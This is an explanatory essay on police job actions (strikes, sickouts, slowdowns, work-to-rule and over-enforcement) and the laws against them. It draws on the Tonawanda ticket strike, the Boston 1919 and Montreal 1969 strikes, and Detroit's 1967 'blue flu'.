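# Police strikes, sickouts and slowdowns as pressure on civilian authorities

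## How police withhold work, and why they often hide it

Police officers sometimes do less work to pressure a government, often for better pay or the end of a disciplinary case. Police went on strike in Britain in 1918 and 1919, in Boston in 1919 and in Montreal in 1969. In the 1970s, police stopped work in New York, Baltimore, San Francisco, New Orleans and some smaller American cities. State police in Brazil have walked out several times since 2001. Sometimes officers declare a strike and name their demands. Often, particularly in the United States, they call in sick on the same morning, or come to work but write hardly any tickets, and then deny that they are protesting.

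Denying a protest helps officers and unions avoid punishment. Most American states forbid police to strike, but a government can punish only those it can show to have broken the ban. However, a mayor who cannot tell a protest from an ordinary drop in police work has no reason to offer anything. Officers who want concessions without penalties therefore need a protest that city hall recognises but nobody can quite prove at a hearing.

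### The forms, from open to hidden

Withholding effort here means that police do less than they could. It takes five main forms, which the table orders by how obviously each is a refusal.

| Form | What the officer does | What the public sees | What a commander can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Openly refuses to work | Empty posts and a stated demand | Nearly everything, since the strikers announce it |
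| Sickout ("blue flu") | Calls in sick at the same time as many colleagues | Thin patrols, usually for a few days | The absences, and that so many illnesses at once are unlikely; seldom that a given officer was well |
| Slowdown | Reports for duty but makes fewer arrests, writes fewer tickets or responds more slowly | Often nothing at first | A fall in the totals, but not which stops an officer ought to have made |
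| Work-to-rule | Follows every rule to the letter, or does only what is strictly required | Delays, with a regulation as the stated reason | A break with normal practice, though each act is correct |
| Over-enforcement | Tickets every trivial violation | A burst of tickets | An unusual rise, though each ticket may be valid |

The California Highway Patrol's *Job Action Contingency Planning Manual* (2019) is a handbook for managers in the state's road police who face these tactics. Its instructions get more complicated as the protest gets less open. An officer who fails to appear without telling anyone that he is striking is classed as absent without leave, and the suggested response is to contact him and find out why. The *Sick-Out* chapter defines a sickout as an organised withholding of services "under the pretext of illness", so the commander has to show that the officers are not really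 ill. The *Slowdown* chapter defines a slowdown as an intentional, temporary drop in work that aims to change the terms of employment. This definition is even harder to apply, because a fall in output does not show whether officers intended it or what they wanted to achieve, and the manual requires the commander to investigate personally.

Even officers might sometimes struggle to say whether a slowdown was organised, because an unhappy workforce can slow down without anyone planning it. After Aurora, Illinois, laid off eight officers in 2011, traffic stops fell by double digits. Kristen Ziman, a commander there, blamed low morale and anger, according to a story carried by the public radio station WFDD. She called it "blue flu", though by the usual definition it was closer to a slowdown.

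Police can also withhold leniency by over-enforcing the law. Burpo's *Police Labor Movement* discusses ticketing campaigns alongside the blue flu as a form of police protest. Motorists are used to warnings and to a few miles an hour of tolerance, and officers who stop granting them can infuriate a city's residents while enforcing the law exactly as written. The California Highway Patrol calls this an "enforcement speed-up", and its *Enforcement Speed-Up* chapter covers the voiding of tickets and conferences with prosecutors and courts.

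### Why supervisors cannot simply check

A police sergeant can't measure officers' work as easily as a factory manager can count output, because officers are scattered across a district, mostly out of sight, and much of their job consists of deciding whether to act at all. Joseph Goldstein (1998), in *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process*, pointed out that legislatures write criminal laws as if they were commands, but in practice officers' decisions not to use those laws largely set the outer limit of enforcement. These decisions are hard to see because letting a driver go by, unlike making an arrest, produces no paperwork for a supervisor to review.

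A department also cannot solve the problem by ordering its officers to enforce everything. Herman Goldstein, in *Police Discretion*, describes a city manager who used parking meters to explain the choice to the council. More drivers would overstay if officers rarely checked the meters, while an officer at every meter could issue a summons (a written order to pay a fine or appear in court) the moment the time ran out. The council could decide how many officers to pay for between those extremes. Every police force operates somewhere between them, so no fixed amount of enforcement counts as a full day's work. Officers who do less are departing from a habit, which is hard to hold them to.

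Proactive policing, meaning the stops, summonses and minor arrests that officers start themselves, is the natural work to cut because its absence is harder to notice. When a resident calls for help, a dispatcher logs the time and somebody is waiting for the car, but nobody is waiting for an officer to make a stop, and no call log shows that one was skipped. A speaker in a radio story that WEAA (2015) carried said that an officer who sees an armed robbery will do what is needed, "but you're not going out looking for the bad guys".

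Departments can count arrests, summonses and response times, but these are at best rough signs of the safety that officials and residents want. The Police Foundation's *Guidelines and Papers from the National Symposium on Police Labor Relations* (1974), issued by a meeting of mayors, police chiefs and union officials, warned that a system built on counting arrests could raise their quantity with "a devastating effect on quality". The participants also recognized that better measures were hard to find, because deterrence consists of crimes that do not happen. A fall in tickets may therefore show that officers are working less, but separate evidence is needed to show that anyone is less safe.

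### Principal, agent and pressure

In economists' terms, elected officials are the *principal*, who assigns a task, and the police are the *agent*, who carries it out. Problems arise when the two want different things and the principal cannot observe how hard the agent is working. A mayor sees totals, such as the number of arrests, but these depend on staffing, the weather, the amount of crime and luck as well as police effort.

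Police who slow down in a dispute want the shortfall to have consequences for somebody else, unlike ordinary shirkers, who work less because it is pleasant and hope nobody finds out. When officers cut their effort, service gets worse or at least appears to, and residents look for someone to blame. The outcome depends on attribution, the question of who or what caused the fall in service. If residents blame the mayor, the mayor has a reason to concede, but if they blame the officers, the mayor can punish them and even gain by it. The Boston police who went on strike in 1919 lost their jobs.

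Strikes and slowdowns are not interchangeable. A strike makes it obvious that the service was lost because of a grievance and shows who is responsible, while a slowdown makes both less clear.

### The case for banning police strikes, and the case against

Thirty-six US states prohibit public-sector strikes and three more presumably do, according to an August 2025 count in *The Legal Landscape of Public Sector Strikes* (2025), published by the NEA, a national teachers' union. Police face a ban in almost every state, including states that let other public employees strike. Pennsylvania allows most public employees to strike but not police, firefighters, prison guards or court employees, according to OnLabor, which traces the police and fire bans back to Boston. Departments also have their own rules. The Minneapolis Police Department's *5-204* (1988) denies officers any right to strike, stop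 work or slow down. Britain has also barred police strikes since 1919, but a Dutch court affirmed in 2007 that police in the Netherlands may strike.

The main argument for banning police strikes is that they hurt residents, who have no other police force to turn to. The people most exposed also take no part in the bargaining. In a strike against a car maker, by contrast, the company loses sales and buyers go elsewhere. Calvin Coolidge, governor of Massachusetts during the Boston strike, said there was "no right to strike against the public safety". Franklin Roosevelt, who signed the law protecting private-sector unions, called strikes by public employees "unthinkable". Participants in the 1974 symposium, including union officials, agreed that both strikes and lesser job actions were "unconscionable".

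The police side argues that the threat of a strike gives a private employer a reason to compromise, whereas a city whose police cannot strike can keep negotiating without conceding anything. Chuck Russo, who teaches at American Military University, writes that in many states collective bargaining gives officers a voice and not much else. Russo particularly objects that courts in Michigan and Rhode Island have let governments abandon agreements after employees had already made concessions. On that basis, Russo defends a sickout in Memphis, where about a quarter of the force called in sick over cuts to health-care subsidies.

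Russo identifies a real imbalance, but that does not make a sickout the right remedy. The usual substitute for a strike is binding arbitration, in which a neutral third party settles the dispute and both sides must accept the result. The 1974 participants listed arbitration as a possible remedy, and they condemned strikes while also demanding a working way to resolve disputes. Banning strikes without providing an alternative leaves the grievance unresolved and may not even prevent strikes. *Collective Bargaining and Compulsory Arbitration* (Ichniowski, 1981), a study of how bargaining laws affect police strike rates, noted that government employees staged 481 strikes in 1978, then a record, although such strikes were illegal with few exceptions.

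### The Taylor Law and its penalties

New York's Taylor Law, passed in 1967, bans public employees from striking in exchange for bargaining rights. The legislature's statement of purpose, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Service Law Section 200*, promises them the right to organise and requires governments to negotiate with their unions. The stated aim is to keep government running without interruption.

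New York's current law, *Prohibition of strikes* (New York State Senate, 2014), requires the government to deduct twice an employee's daily pay for each day or part of a day on strike, minus any pay already withheld for the absence. A striker therefore loses two days' pay for each day missed, including the pay for that day, and may also face dismissal or other discipline. At the time Ichniowski compared the two states, Wisconsin fined strikers ten dollars a day.

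Unions face separate penalties. The state's Public Employment Relations Board can suspend the deduction of union dues from members' pay, and courts can fine unions for defying an order. In a decision published by the New York State Unified Court System, a judge fined New York City's transit workers' union $2.5 million for an open strike in December 2005 that ended on its third day. The New York State Assembly's *New York Assembly Bill A02293* (2025) would rewrite the law's provisions on the right to strike.

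Hiding a slowdown can make it harder for an employer to use New York's legal presumption against strikers. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2023) defines a strike to include any "concerted stoppage of work or slowdown". Anyone who "abstains wholly or in part" from normal duties without permission on a date "when a strike occurs" is presumed to be on strike, and has the burden of proving otherwise at a hearing. If officers are picketing the station house, nobody disputes that a strike is occurring, but if they are all at work and writing few tickets, the employer has to establish that there is a strike before it can use the presumption.

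Proving a union responsible is even harder. Police in Yonkers staged two sickouts in 1977. An appellate court dismissed the charge against their union and noted in its opinion, reproduced by Leagle, that apparently nobody had charged the individual officers. The state's highest court then restored the finding against the union. According to NYPPL's *Police sick-out violates Taylor Law* (2011), mass participation alone would not have been enough, and statements by the union's leaders were part of the additional evidence.

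The same kind of evidence decided the leading New York case on work-to-rule, which concerned bus drivers. In January 1980, just after an interim pay arrangement expired, drivers in Nassau County began reporting equipment defects before their runs instead of afterwards, as usual, and many buses never left the depot. The defects were real, and driving some of those buses would have broken traffic law. Judge Jones (1983), in *Local 252, Transport Workers Union of America*, still upheld the board's finding of a strike, because the drivers' concern for the rules was a pretext. The union president had held "safety classes" in advance, warned management of "big trouble" if there was no contract, and later thanked members in a newsletter for their unity in the "bus safety check". Jones left open whether workers who refuse to break the law for sincere reasons are on strike.

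A union that reads these decisions will learn to keep quiet. Joe Giacalone, a former New York police sergeant, told Business Insider that the city's unions know better than to call a slowdown, and that a fed-up officer may decide alone to stop writing summonses. Silence removes the most convenient evidence against a union but does not fully protect it. The Empire Center, a New York policy group, reports that unions have sometimes lost dues collection for failing to prevent sickouts they never authorised.

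### A ticket strike in Tonawanda

In 2025 the Town of Tonawanda, near Buffalo, tried to prove a slowdown mostly from numbers. The town said it began on January 15, hours after an officer received disciplinary charges, and lasted until February 5. WBEN's *Town of Tonawanda releases preliminary findings on charge of illegal police strike* reports that officers wrote 123 tickets in that period, compared with 557 in the same weeks of 2024 and at least 439 in each of the three years before that.

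The union gave ordinary explanations for the low ticket count. Its president, Andy Thompson, told Fox News that it had snowed every day, that officers had spent 16 hours in mandatory firearms training and that seven colleagues had just left. Thompson noted that ticket quotas are illegal in New York, so the town could compare the count only with the number officers usually wrote, not with a required number. The union also disputed the count, putting it above 300.

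The town's best evidence compared officers within the department. Six were still on probation, and the town believed the union had told them to stay out of the protest. They averaged 0.89 tickets per day worked, while the other 48 officers averaged 0.14. Snow would have affected both groups, and the town had excluded days spent on training and similar duties. Thompson averaged 0.91 tickets a day in 2024, wrote none on eight of nine days worked during the alleged strike, then wrote nine in the eight days worked after it. Six officers make a small comparison group, and recruits may write more tickets than veterans anyway. But Januaries in earlier years had averaged between 0.8 and 1.3 tickets per day, which suggests that the veterans' rate had fallen and that coordination is by far the most likely explanation.

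The union continued to insist that the strike "never happened", Watson reported in *N.Y. town accuses police officers of participating in ticket 'strike'*. It called the investigation "erroneous and flawed" in BTPM NPR's *Relations between Town of Tonawanda and police force worsen with Taylor Law* (2025). After the state board adjourned its hearing, the two sides reached a tentative settlement in June. The settlement halved the officers' fines and cost the union one month of dues, according to BTPM NPR's *Town of Tonawanda, police union, reach tentative agreement over alleged ticket strike* (2025). The town supervisor called this an admission, while the union declined to comment.

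The fines were modest even before the settlement. The town treated each officer as having struck for one hour a day and docked two hours' pay for it. For an officer earning $50 an hour on eight-hour shifts, nine days of open striking would have cost $7,200 under the same two-for-one rule. Nine days of the Tonawanda slowdown would have cost that officer $900 at first and about $450 after the settlement, even though the town had taken the trouble to build a case. The president of the state's largest police union federation called the charge unprecedented. If that is right, New York officers had usually not been fined for ticket slowdowns.

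## Open strikes: Boston in 1919 and Montreal in 1969

Police who strike openly give up the protection that Tonawanda's officers had. When police struck in Boston in September 1919 and in Montreal in October 1969, everyone knew that they had stopped work and what they wanted. Both cities had riots within hours. Boston's strikers never got their jobs back, while Quebec's government ordered Montreal's officers back to work and then changed who paid for them.

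### Boston: low pay and two employers

At the start of 1919 the best-paid patrolmen in Boston earned $1,400 a year. *Police Reform and the Boston Police Strike of 1919* (Roberts, 1990) reports that the city adopted that pay scale in 1913, but officials had drawn it up in 1898, and prices rose 37% while they argued about it. Wartime inflation followed, and by the end of the war veteran officers earned half as much as carpenters and mechanics. A patrolman on the top rate made $27 a week, while a shipyard worker could make $75. Day men worked 73 hours a week, night men 83 and wagon crews 98. Officers also had to buy their own uniforms and equipment, which cost about $207, and they complained of vermin and too few beds in the older station houses. One station had four toilets and one bathtub for 135 men.

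In 1917 the officers' association, the Boston Social Club, began asking for a $200 raise. Mayor Andrew Peters made several smaller offers, which the club rejected, before agreeing to the full amount in May 1919. The city's firefighters, who had campaigned alongside the police, dropped their threat to strike when they got the same $200. The raise increased police pay by 14% to 28%. Estimates of the rise in the cost of living since 1913 range from 76% to 106%, the figure Roberts gives, so officers were still much poorer than before the war. The new maximum salary of $1,600 was $25 more than government economists thought a family of five needed for a year.

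Peters did not run the police department. The state's Republican legislature had taken control of the police from the city in 1885, soon after Boston elected its first Irish Catholic mayor, and from 1906 the governor appointed a single commissioner, who controlled discipline and daily management. The city still funded the department, and patrolmen's pay could change only if the mayor and the commissioner agreed. Roberts argues that this arrangement left the department short of money, because a mayor who could not hand out police jobs had little reason to spend on it. In 1914 Mayor James Michael Curley even tried to take the new pay scale away from 200 officers.

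Boston's police therefore answered to two authorities, neither of which could settle the whole dispute. This became important when the dispute moved from pay to the right to join a union. A strike would hurt Boston's residents, who could punish the mayor for it, but the decision about the union belonged to a state official they could not vote out.

### The union and the Storrow compromise

That official was Edwin Curtis, a former mayor known for his hostility to organised labour. He became commissioner in December 1918 after the popular Stephen O'Meara died. Curtis supported the $200 raise, but he refused to meet the Social Club, set up his own grievance committee that met once, and forbade officers to appear before the state legislature without his permission. The officers had never had much success with the city, and now they could not freely lobby the state either, so they looked for allies.

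The obvious ally for Boston's police was the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the country's largest group of unions, with more than three million members. The AFL had turned police away since 1897, but its convention in June 1919 voted to admit them, and 65 police organisations applied within nine weeks. Boston's firefighters, library staff and city clerks already belonged, with little objection from anyone. On August 1 about 1,400 officers met, and some 940 voted to join while the rest abstained. The charter arrived on August 9, and two days later Curtis banned officers from belonging to any organisation connected with an outside body, except veterans' groups.

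Curtis argued that police have to keep order when other workers strike, and that an officer who belongs to the same federation as the strikers might not do so fairly. This was a reasonable worry in 1919, when about a fifth of American workers took part in a labour dispute and Boston had at least forty strikes between the end of April and the start of August. The union's lawyers answered that Curtis could still punish any officer who neglected his duty, regardless of his union membership. They also cited a state law against making workers promise to stay out of unions. Curtis replied that policemen were officers of the state, not employees. The members accepted the charter anyway on August 15, and Curtis brought charges against 19 of their leaders.

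Other Boston unions were by now talking about a general strike in support of the police. Peters, who wanted to avoid one, appointed a committee of 34 citizens under James Storrow, an investment banker. Storrow agreed with Curtis that the police should stay out of the AFL, but he saw no harm in a union of their own. Under his committee's plan, the officers would give up their AFL charter and keep an independent union to deal with hours, wages and physical conditions. Three citizens, chosen jointly by the mayor, the commissioner and the union, would investigate and report on working conditions. Similar panels would look into later disputes, except disciplinary ones. No officer would be penalized for having joined the AFL, so Curtis would have to drop the 19 cases.

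The union's lawyers, who had been urging its leaders to trade the charter for guaranteed improvements, recommended the plan. Storrow later said he had been confident that the leaders would approve it. On this evidence, the officers valued the AFL charter mostly as a means to an end and could have given it up.

Peters endorsed the plan and sent it to Curtis on Saturday, September 6. Curtis left for his home in Nahant, outside the city, without answering. The Office of the Police Commissioner's daily ledger, *Police records* (1919), has a single line for that day, which says there was no executive session, on the commissioner's orders. Peters and Storrow gave the plan to the newspapers, and on Monday every major morning paper in Boston supported it. The *Boston Post*, which had many Irish working-class readers, called it "a happy solution of the whole difficulty". The conservative *Boston Herald*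 told the police to give up their charter and told Curtis it expected him to accept the plan.

Curtis refused the same day. He later wrote in his annual report that he could not understand why anyone expected him to "dicker" with men who had broken a rule, and that the plan deserved discussion only after they had corrected the violation. He also said that the law gave him no power to share his authority. This is a better objection to the citizens' panels than to dropping the charges, because Curtis had written the rule himself four weeks earlier and could have withdrawn it.

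That evening he found all 19 men guilty and suspended them, and the union voted 1,134 to 2 to strike. The officers may have been less keen than the vote suggests. *Police Unions, Then and Now* (2016), in The Saturday Evening Post, reports that George Pattullo, a reporter of the time, found that most patrolmen felt a vocal minority and an unresponsive city government had pushed them into striking. The hundreds of abstentions in August fit that account. By September, though, voting against a strike would have meant abandoning the 19 suspended men.

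Peters and Storrow could now turn only to the governor, Calvin Coolidge, a Republican like Curtis. Coolidge had spent the weekend out of town without telling anyone where he was going. When they finally met him, he would not help. He wrote to Peters that nobody had authority to interfere with the commissioner's orders, and that if working conditions were bad, the mayor and the city council should improve them.

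### Two nights and nine deaths

At 5:45 p.m. on Tuesday, September 9, officers began to walk out, and 1,117 of the city's 1,544 patrolmen joined the strike. Curtis had announced that he was ready for anything, but he expected most of the force to stay and had not called out the volunteers the department had been recruiting since August. The state assigned 100 officers from the Metropolitan Park Police, a separate force, to fill in, but 58 of them refused and were suspended.

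Some businesses had prepared better than the commissioner. His office's ledger shows that in the week before the strike it appointed special police officers to guard department stores, theatres and banks at their request. The brokers Hornblower & Weeks got twelve on September 5. The office granted 24 licences to carry a revolver on Monday, September 8, and more than four times as many on Tuesday.

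The first night began with pranks and ended with looting. Crowds threw rocks at streetcars, overturned vendors' carts and smashed shop windows. The trouble stayed in certain districts, and the *New York Times* reported that most of the city was as peaceful as usual. In the morning Peters called out the State Guard units based in Boston. He also took command of the police from Curtis under an old law that let the mayor do so during a riot.

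The second night was deadlier, mainly because the guardsmen had little idea how to handle a crowd. Gunfire in South Boston killed two people, and cavalry charged a crowd in Scollay Square. Nine people died over several days, although Roberts counts eight. Guardsmen shot eight of the nine, including a 20-year-old who refused to leave a dice game. A car-parts dealer shot the ninth, Richard Reemts, a striking policeman who had disarmed two strikebreaking officers.

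Damage to property was small by comparison. Businesses claimed about $35,000 from the city, which paid $34,000. The claims came to less than the police payroll for an ordinary week, which was $55,253 for the week ending September 4, according to the ledger. They exclude any losses that nobody claimed, but are still hard to reconcile with many newspapers' accounts of a city in ruins.

### How refusing to compromise paid off for Coolidge

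Boston's newspapers turned against the strikers at once. The *Post* had praised the Storrow plan on Monday because it contained "neither victory nor defeat", but after the first night it blamed the police for "this saturnalia of looting". The *Herald* wrote that the strikers should never have been policemen. Many papers elsewhere called the strike Bolshevism, and President Woodrow Wilson called it "a crime against civilization". Many of the strikers were veterans, and they pointed out that the country had welcomed them home as heroes only months before.

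Americans were already frightened of revolution in 1919, and some of these newspapers would have attacked even a peaceful police strike. But days earlier the Boston editors had supported a deal with the union and told Curtis to accept it. If he had rejected it and the police had stayed at work, he would have had to explain why. After the strike, few people asked why he had turned down the compromise or left the city unguarded, because the strikers were easier to blame. Senator Robert La Follette of Wisconsin did make a similar charge against Coolidge in 1925, saying he had refused to act until there was a riot and then claimed the credit for restoring order.

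On September 11, Coolidge called out the entire State Guard, took control of the police from Peters and put Curtis back in charge. By his own account, he acted partly to prevent a settlement. He later wrote in his autobiography that if Curtis had stayed sidelined, the discharged men "might be taken back and the cause lost".

The next day Samuel Gompers, the president of the AFL, sent telegrams to Coolidge and Peters asking them to let the strikers return and to leave the question of the union until after a national labour conference in October. Wilson had asked for a similar delay in Washington, where officials had also banned police from the AFL. The strikers voted unanimously to go back. On September 13 Coolidge replied that the matter was up to Curtis, and Curtis declared all 1,117 positions vacant in a single order.

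Gompers wrote again, accusing Curtis of taking an "autocratic and unwarranted position". Coolidge answered that Washington was a poor comparison because its police had not gone on strike. His reply also said there was no right to strike against the public safety, and newspapers across the country reprinted that line. Within a few weeks Coolidge received about 70,000 letters and telegrams of support. Gompers soon told a Senate committee that police had no right to strike. Boston's other unions had promised the police "every atom of support", but their leaders now decided it was not a good time for a general strike.

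In November Governor Coolidge won re-election with 62% of the vote against an opponent who wanted to take the strikers back. He lost Boston, a strongly Democratic city, by only about 5,000 votes. The officers had hoped the strike would make it hard for the authorities to refuse them, but Coolidge himself said it had made him nationally known. The Republicans nominated him for vice-president in 1920, and he became president when Warren Harding died in 1923.

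### Who got the raise

The strikers never returned. The state's highest court rejected their petition in November 1919, and officials were still turning down their appeals in 1937. Their replacements started on $1,400, up from about $930 under the May raise, and the department now paid for their uniforms. This time Peters approved the pay without complaint. Four days after the strike began, Curtis ordered daily inspections of the station houses and told his captains to have the vermin exterminated. The city council authorised plans for a new station to replace an infested one near City Hall. New York and Washington also responded to the strike by raising police pay and improving conditions.

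The strike brought about most of what the officers had wanted before they thought of joining the AFL, but other people received the benefits. It also ended police unions for a time, since the AFL had revoked its last police charters by the end of 1920.

Replacing the force was expensive. Bostonians raised $472,000 to help pay for the State Guard, which stayed until December 21. That was more than 13 times the amount claimed for looting. Curtis had to ask for lower entry standards to find enough recruits. In the 14 months after the strike, 253 officers resigned and the department discharged 84, compared with an average of eight discharges a year before the strike. Members of the garment workers' union refused to sew uniforms for the new men, who had to report for duty in their own clothes.

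Officials elsewhere had settled very similar disputes. In September 1918, 450 police in Cincinnati walked out after five colleagues were suspended, and announced that they would try to join the AFL. Three days later the mayor let them return without punishment in exchange for dropping the AFL plan. In London a month earlier, 6,000 officers had struck over a colleague dismissed for union activity, and had won a large raise and a promise to reinstate him. Cincinnati's mayor offered roughly what Storrow proposed a year later, but he had the authority to offer it, while Peters had to ask Curtis. The national mood had also hardened by September 1919, so even a mayor with full control of the Boston police might have found it hard to take strikers back after two nights of looting. But such a mayor could have accepted the compromise the day before the strike, which would probably have prevented it.

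### Montreal: a "day of study"

In 1969 a Montreal constable earned $7,300 a year. The police union wanted $9,200, to match what Toronto's police earned, and argued that Montreal was the more dangerous city. Two officers had died on duty in 1968. The Front de libération du Québec (FLQ), which wanted a socialist Quebec independent of Canada, had links to 75 bombings between August 1968 and February 1969, and the police had to disarm the bombs that had not gone off. The city's police director also counted 97 demonstrations in 1969 that had required officers, according to historyofrights.ca's *1969 Bylaw 3926 (Montreal)*.

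The dispute went to arbitration, and the arbitrators awarded an extra $1,180, less than two-thirds of what the union had asked for. Montreal was heavily in debt after hosting Expo 67, the 1967 world's fair, and could offer little more. The city had also appointed the arbitration committee, which must have made the award look less neutral. Montreal's officers, unlike Boston's, had a hearing through arbitration, and they struck because they were unhappy with the award.

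On the morning of October 7 the police left all 17 stations empty and gathered in a sports arena for what they called a "day of study", though it was plainly a strike. Firefighters joined them. The provincial government sent in 400 officers from its own force, the Sûreté du Québec, and another 400 by the end of the day. The premier of Quebec, Jean-Jacques Bertrand, called the legislature into emergency session to order the strikers back to work.

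The day was fairly quiet for most residents. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot* calls it "mostly peaceful", although it reports seven bank robberies, more than 30 armed holdups and more than 450 break-ins. The banks had told their branches to lock most of their cash in vaults, which limited what robbers could take.

The riot started with a separate dispute. Montreal's taxi drivers were furious that the Murray-Hill limousine company had a monopoly on the route to the airport. A year earlier they had blockaded the airport with 250 taxis and burned some of the company's vehicles. At about six in the evening on the day of the strike, a group of drivers gathered outside City Hall to support the police and to denounce the mayor, Jean Drapeau, as corrupt. They then set off for Murray-Hill's garage, along with members of a motorcycle gang and FLQ supporters. Provincial police tried to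 stop the convoy, but striking Montreal officers prevented them.

At the garage people threw rocks and petrol bombs, and the company's guards fired shotguns. The crowd surrounded eight provincial officers, roughed them up and tore off their badges. Shots from the roof killed Corporal Robert Dumas of the provincial police. As the fighting got worse, commanders sent most of the provincial police in the city to the garage, which left downtown almost undefended. Hundreds of looters broke into shops and hotels there while thousands of people watched. By the end of the night they had taken more than $500,000 in goods, and police had arrested about 100 people.

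Bertrand asked the federal government for the army. Soldiers of the Royal 22nd Regiment, a French-speaking unit, arrived shortly after midnight, and the rioting ended. The legislature had passed its back-to-work law during the riot. Montreal had been without regular policing for about 16 hours.

The next day Drapeau's administration said nothing in public. The union's leaders told a press conference that they had been urging the province to find a quick solution (Leclerc, *Les policiers réclament une solution "très, très rapide"*, *Le Devoir*, 1969). Boston's union never got as far as urging Coolidge to do the same. In 1970 the province created a regional government, the Montreal Urban Community, and a single police force for the whole island followed later. The merger dealt with the shortage of money by making the wealthy suburbs help pay for the police.

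The taxi drivers also gained, because Murray-Hill lost its airport monopoly. On November 12, a month after its police had walked out, the city tightened the rules for demonstrators with a bylaw that let its executive take special measures against any gathering that seemed likely to threaten public order. J. P. Gilbert, the police director, had recommended the bylaw in a report that blamed much of the year's violence on a small group of agitators who mixed with large crowds.

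### Blame and compromise in the two cities

In an open strike the public knows who has stopped work, but people can still disagree about who is at fault. Boston's strikers faced the blame alone, and the newspapers condemned them almost unanimously. Montreal's strikers shared the blame, since people could also fault a mayor who had spent heavily on Expo 67, a company with an unpopular monopoly, or the FLQ. Some of the rioters clearly blamed the mayor, and they wrecked a restaurant he owned. A crowd of angry taxi drivers and separatists is a poor guide to what the public as a whole thought, though, and most residents were relieved when the army arrived.

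The demands were also very different. Montreal's officers and the arbitrators were about $720 a year apart for each constable, a difference that could be split. By the time Boston's police walked out, their stated reason was the right to belong to the AFL. Curtis treated this as a question of obedience, which was hard to compromise on. Storrow had proposed a compromise while the officers were still at work, but once they had left, accepting it would have looked like rewarding the looting.

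Who had the power to settle perhaps mattered more. Bertrand's government could both order the strikers back and reorganize local government to find the money. In Boston the mayor controlled the money and the commissioner controlled discipline, while the governor denied having any authority but later intervened to stop the mayor. Boston's officials could also find new policemen fairly easily, because war factories were laying people off and four million soldiers had come home. The State Guard gave them time to recruit. When the strikers offered to return after three days, the authorities no longer needed them.

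Striking openly also made the men easy to punish, since Curtis needed only a list of those who had walked out. Quebec's government could have drawn up a similar list, but it chose to order the officers back to work. A declared strike therefore exposes officers to dismissal, but whether the government dismisses them depends on how badly it needs them and what it would gain by firing them.

### Do the two nights show what happens when police vanish?

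People have often cited these strikes as proof that a city becomes lawless as soon as its police leave. Wilson said that the strikers had left Boston "at the mercy of an army of thugs". In 1944 an association of police chiefs published a pamphlet against police unions that dwelt on the vandalism and looting in Boston, and republished it in 1958.

Montreal's robbery figures give the claim some support. The city had 93 bank robberies in the first six months of 1969, or about one every two days. The seven on the day of the strike were roughly 14 times that rate, even though the banks had hidden most of their money and hundreds of provincial officers were in the city. The robbers had no obvious interest in the taxi dispute or Quebec's independence, and seem simply to have taken advantage of the police's absence. Looting and rioting also followed police strikes in Montreal in December 1918 and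 in Liverpool in August 1919.

More than 400 Boston patrolmen stayed on the job, and Montreal had up to 800 provincial officers, but neither city was adequately policed. Curtis did not deploy his volunteers on the first night, and most of the provincial police in Montreal ended up at one garage. Striking officers made this worse by obstructing their replacements, so some of the disorder came from the strikers' actions rather than their absence.

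Each city was also unusually tense beforehand. Montreal had been through a year of bombings and street fights, and the rioters who started the trouble had chosen as their target a company they had attacked before. A police strike in a calmer city might not have led to similar violence. Roberts mentions no riots in Cincinnati, where the police were out for three days, or in London in 1918. People remember the Boston and Montreal strikes because they went badly, so these two cases cannot show how often police strikes lead to riots. Studies that compare crime across many strikes are a better guide.

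Ten people died in the violence described here, nine in Boston and Corporal Dumas in Montreal, and none is known to have been killed by a looter. Guardsmen shot eight, a businessman shot Reemts, and Dumas died from shots fired from the roof of a building that private guards were defending. The deaths are therefore the part of these events that least fits the popular story of a crime wave. They show a different but real danger of a police strike, which is that inexperienced soldiers and frightened property owners will use guns to do the work of the absent police.

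Boston's riots were over within days, although the old force did not come back and the city needed until late December to recruit enough new men. By the first weekend, larger crowds than usual were strolling through the city centre, and thousands went to a band concert on Boston Common. Several thousand armed guardsmen were on duty, and after the shootings few people wanted to challenge them. The city could evidently stay quiet for months without most of its regular police, as long as somebody else was visibly in charge.

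The two strikes support the narrower conclusion that serious looting can start the same day if most of a big city's police leave at once, everyone knows about it, and nobody competent takes over. An unannounced slowdown is a much weaker test of public order, because officers are still on the street and criminals may not notice that the police are doing less.

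## Sickouts: how the "blue flu" works

A sickout takes officers off the street as a strike does, but each officer gives a lawful reason for staying home. Police are entitled to sick leave, and an officer normally takes it by phoning the station and describing symptoms that nobody can see. Any single call is believable, so the protest is evident only from the number of officers who call in sick.

Suppressing chance as an explanation takes only simple arithmetic. In a force of 1,000 officers where 4% are off sick on an ordinary day, about 40 will be absent, with a standard deviation of about 6 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), if they fall ill independently of one another. If 400 call in sick, that is 58 standard deviations above normal, which chance could not produce. Real illness is not quite independent, because officers share cars and catch each other's colds, and a bad outbreak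 might double or triple the usual number. But if absences rise tenfold overnight in the week that contract talks break down, an outbreak is a very unlikely explanation.

The commander can therefore be nearly certain that officers coordinated. But some officers still fall ill during a protest, so about 40 of the 400 absentees are probably telling the truth. An absentee picked at random is 90% likely to be faking, but that figure can't identify which officers are ill. If the city fines everyone, it fines about 40 people for being ill. To avoid that, it has to investigate 400 separate claims, and most of the absences will be over before anyone looks into them.

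### Detroit, 1967

Detroit had the first major American police strike since Boston's, according to Levi (1974), who interviewed about 150 people in a study of police unions in three cities. Michigan had given public employees the right to bargain in 1965 while still forbidding them to strike. The Detroit Police Officers Association wanted to raise base pay from $8,335 to $10,000. For two years the city would not negotiate over money, first because the law was too new and then because the city did not yet know what it could afford. In April 1967 Mayor Jerome Cavanagh proposed an "austerity budget" with no raises, although he and his police commissioner, Ray Girardin, had said the police deserved more.

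Officers also resented their commanders, who they said enforced a ticket quota by transferring anyone who fell short. In mid-May they began writing fewer tickets. Over the next month they wrote 71.5% fewer than a year earlier, which cost the city as much as $15,000 a day. Criminal arrests stayed at normal levels early in the slowdown. Girardin ordered officers to resume writing tickets and moved 42 veterans from cars and motorcycles to foot patrol. The next day, June 15, more than 300 officers called in sick.

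The union's lawyer, Winston Livingston, also represented the police in Pontiac, Michigan, who had used their accumulated leave all at once the previous autumn. He had explained the tactic to Detroit's officers. On the first day of the sickout he told a television station that 1,000 of them would have the "blue flu" by Monday. Carl Parsell, the union's president, insisted that his members had spontaneously started coughing. "Nobody plans a 'blue flu,'" he told Levi in 1972. But he had also opened three extra union offices around the city to keep in touch with them.

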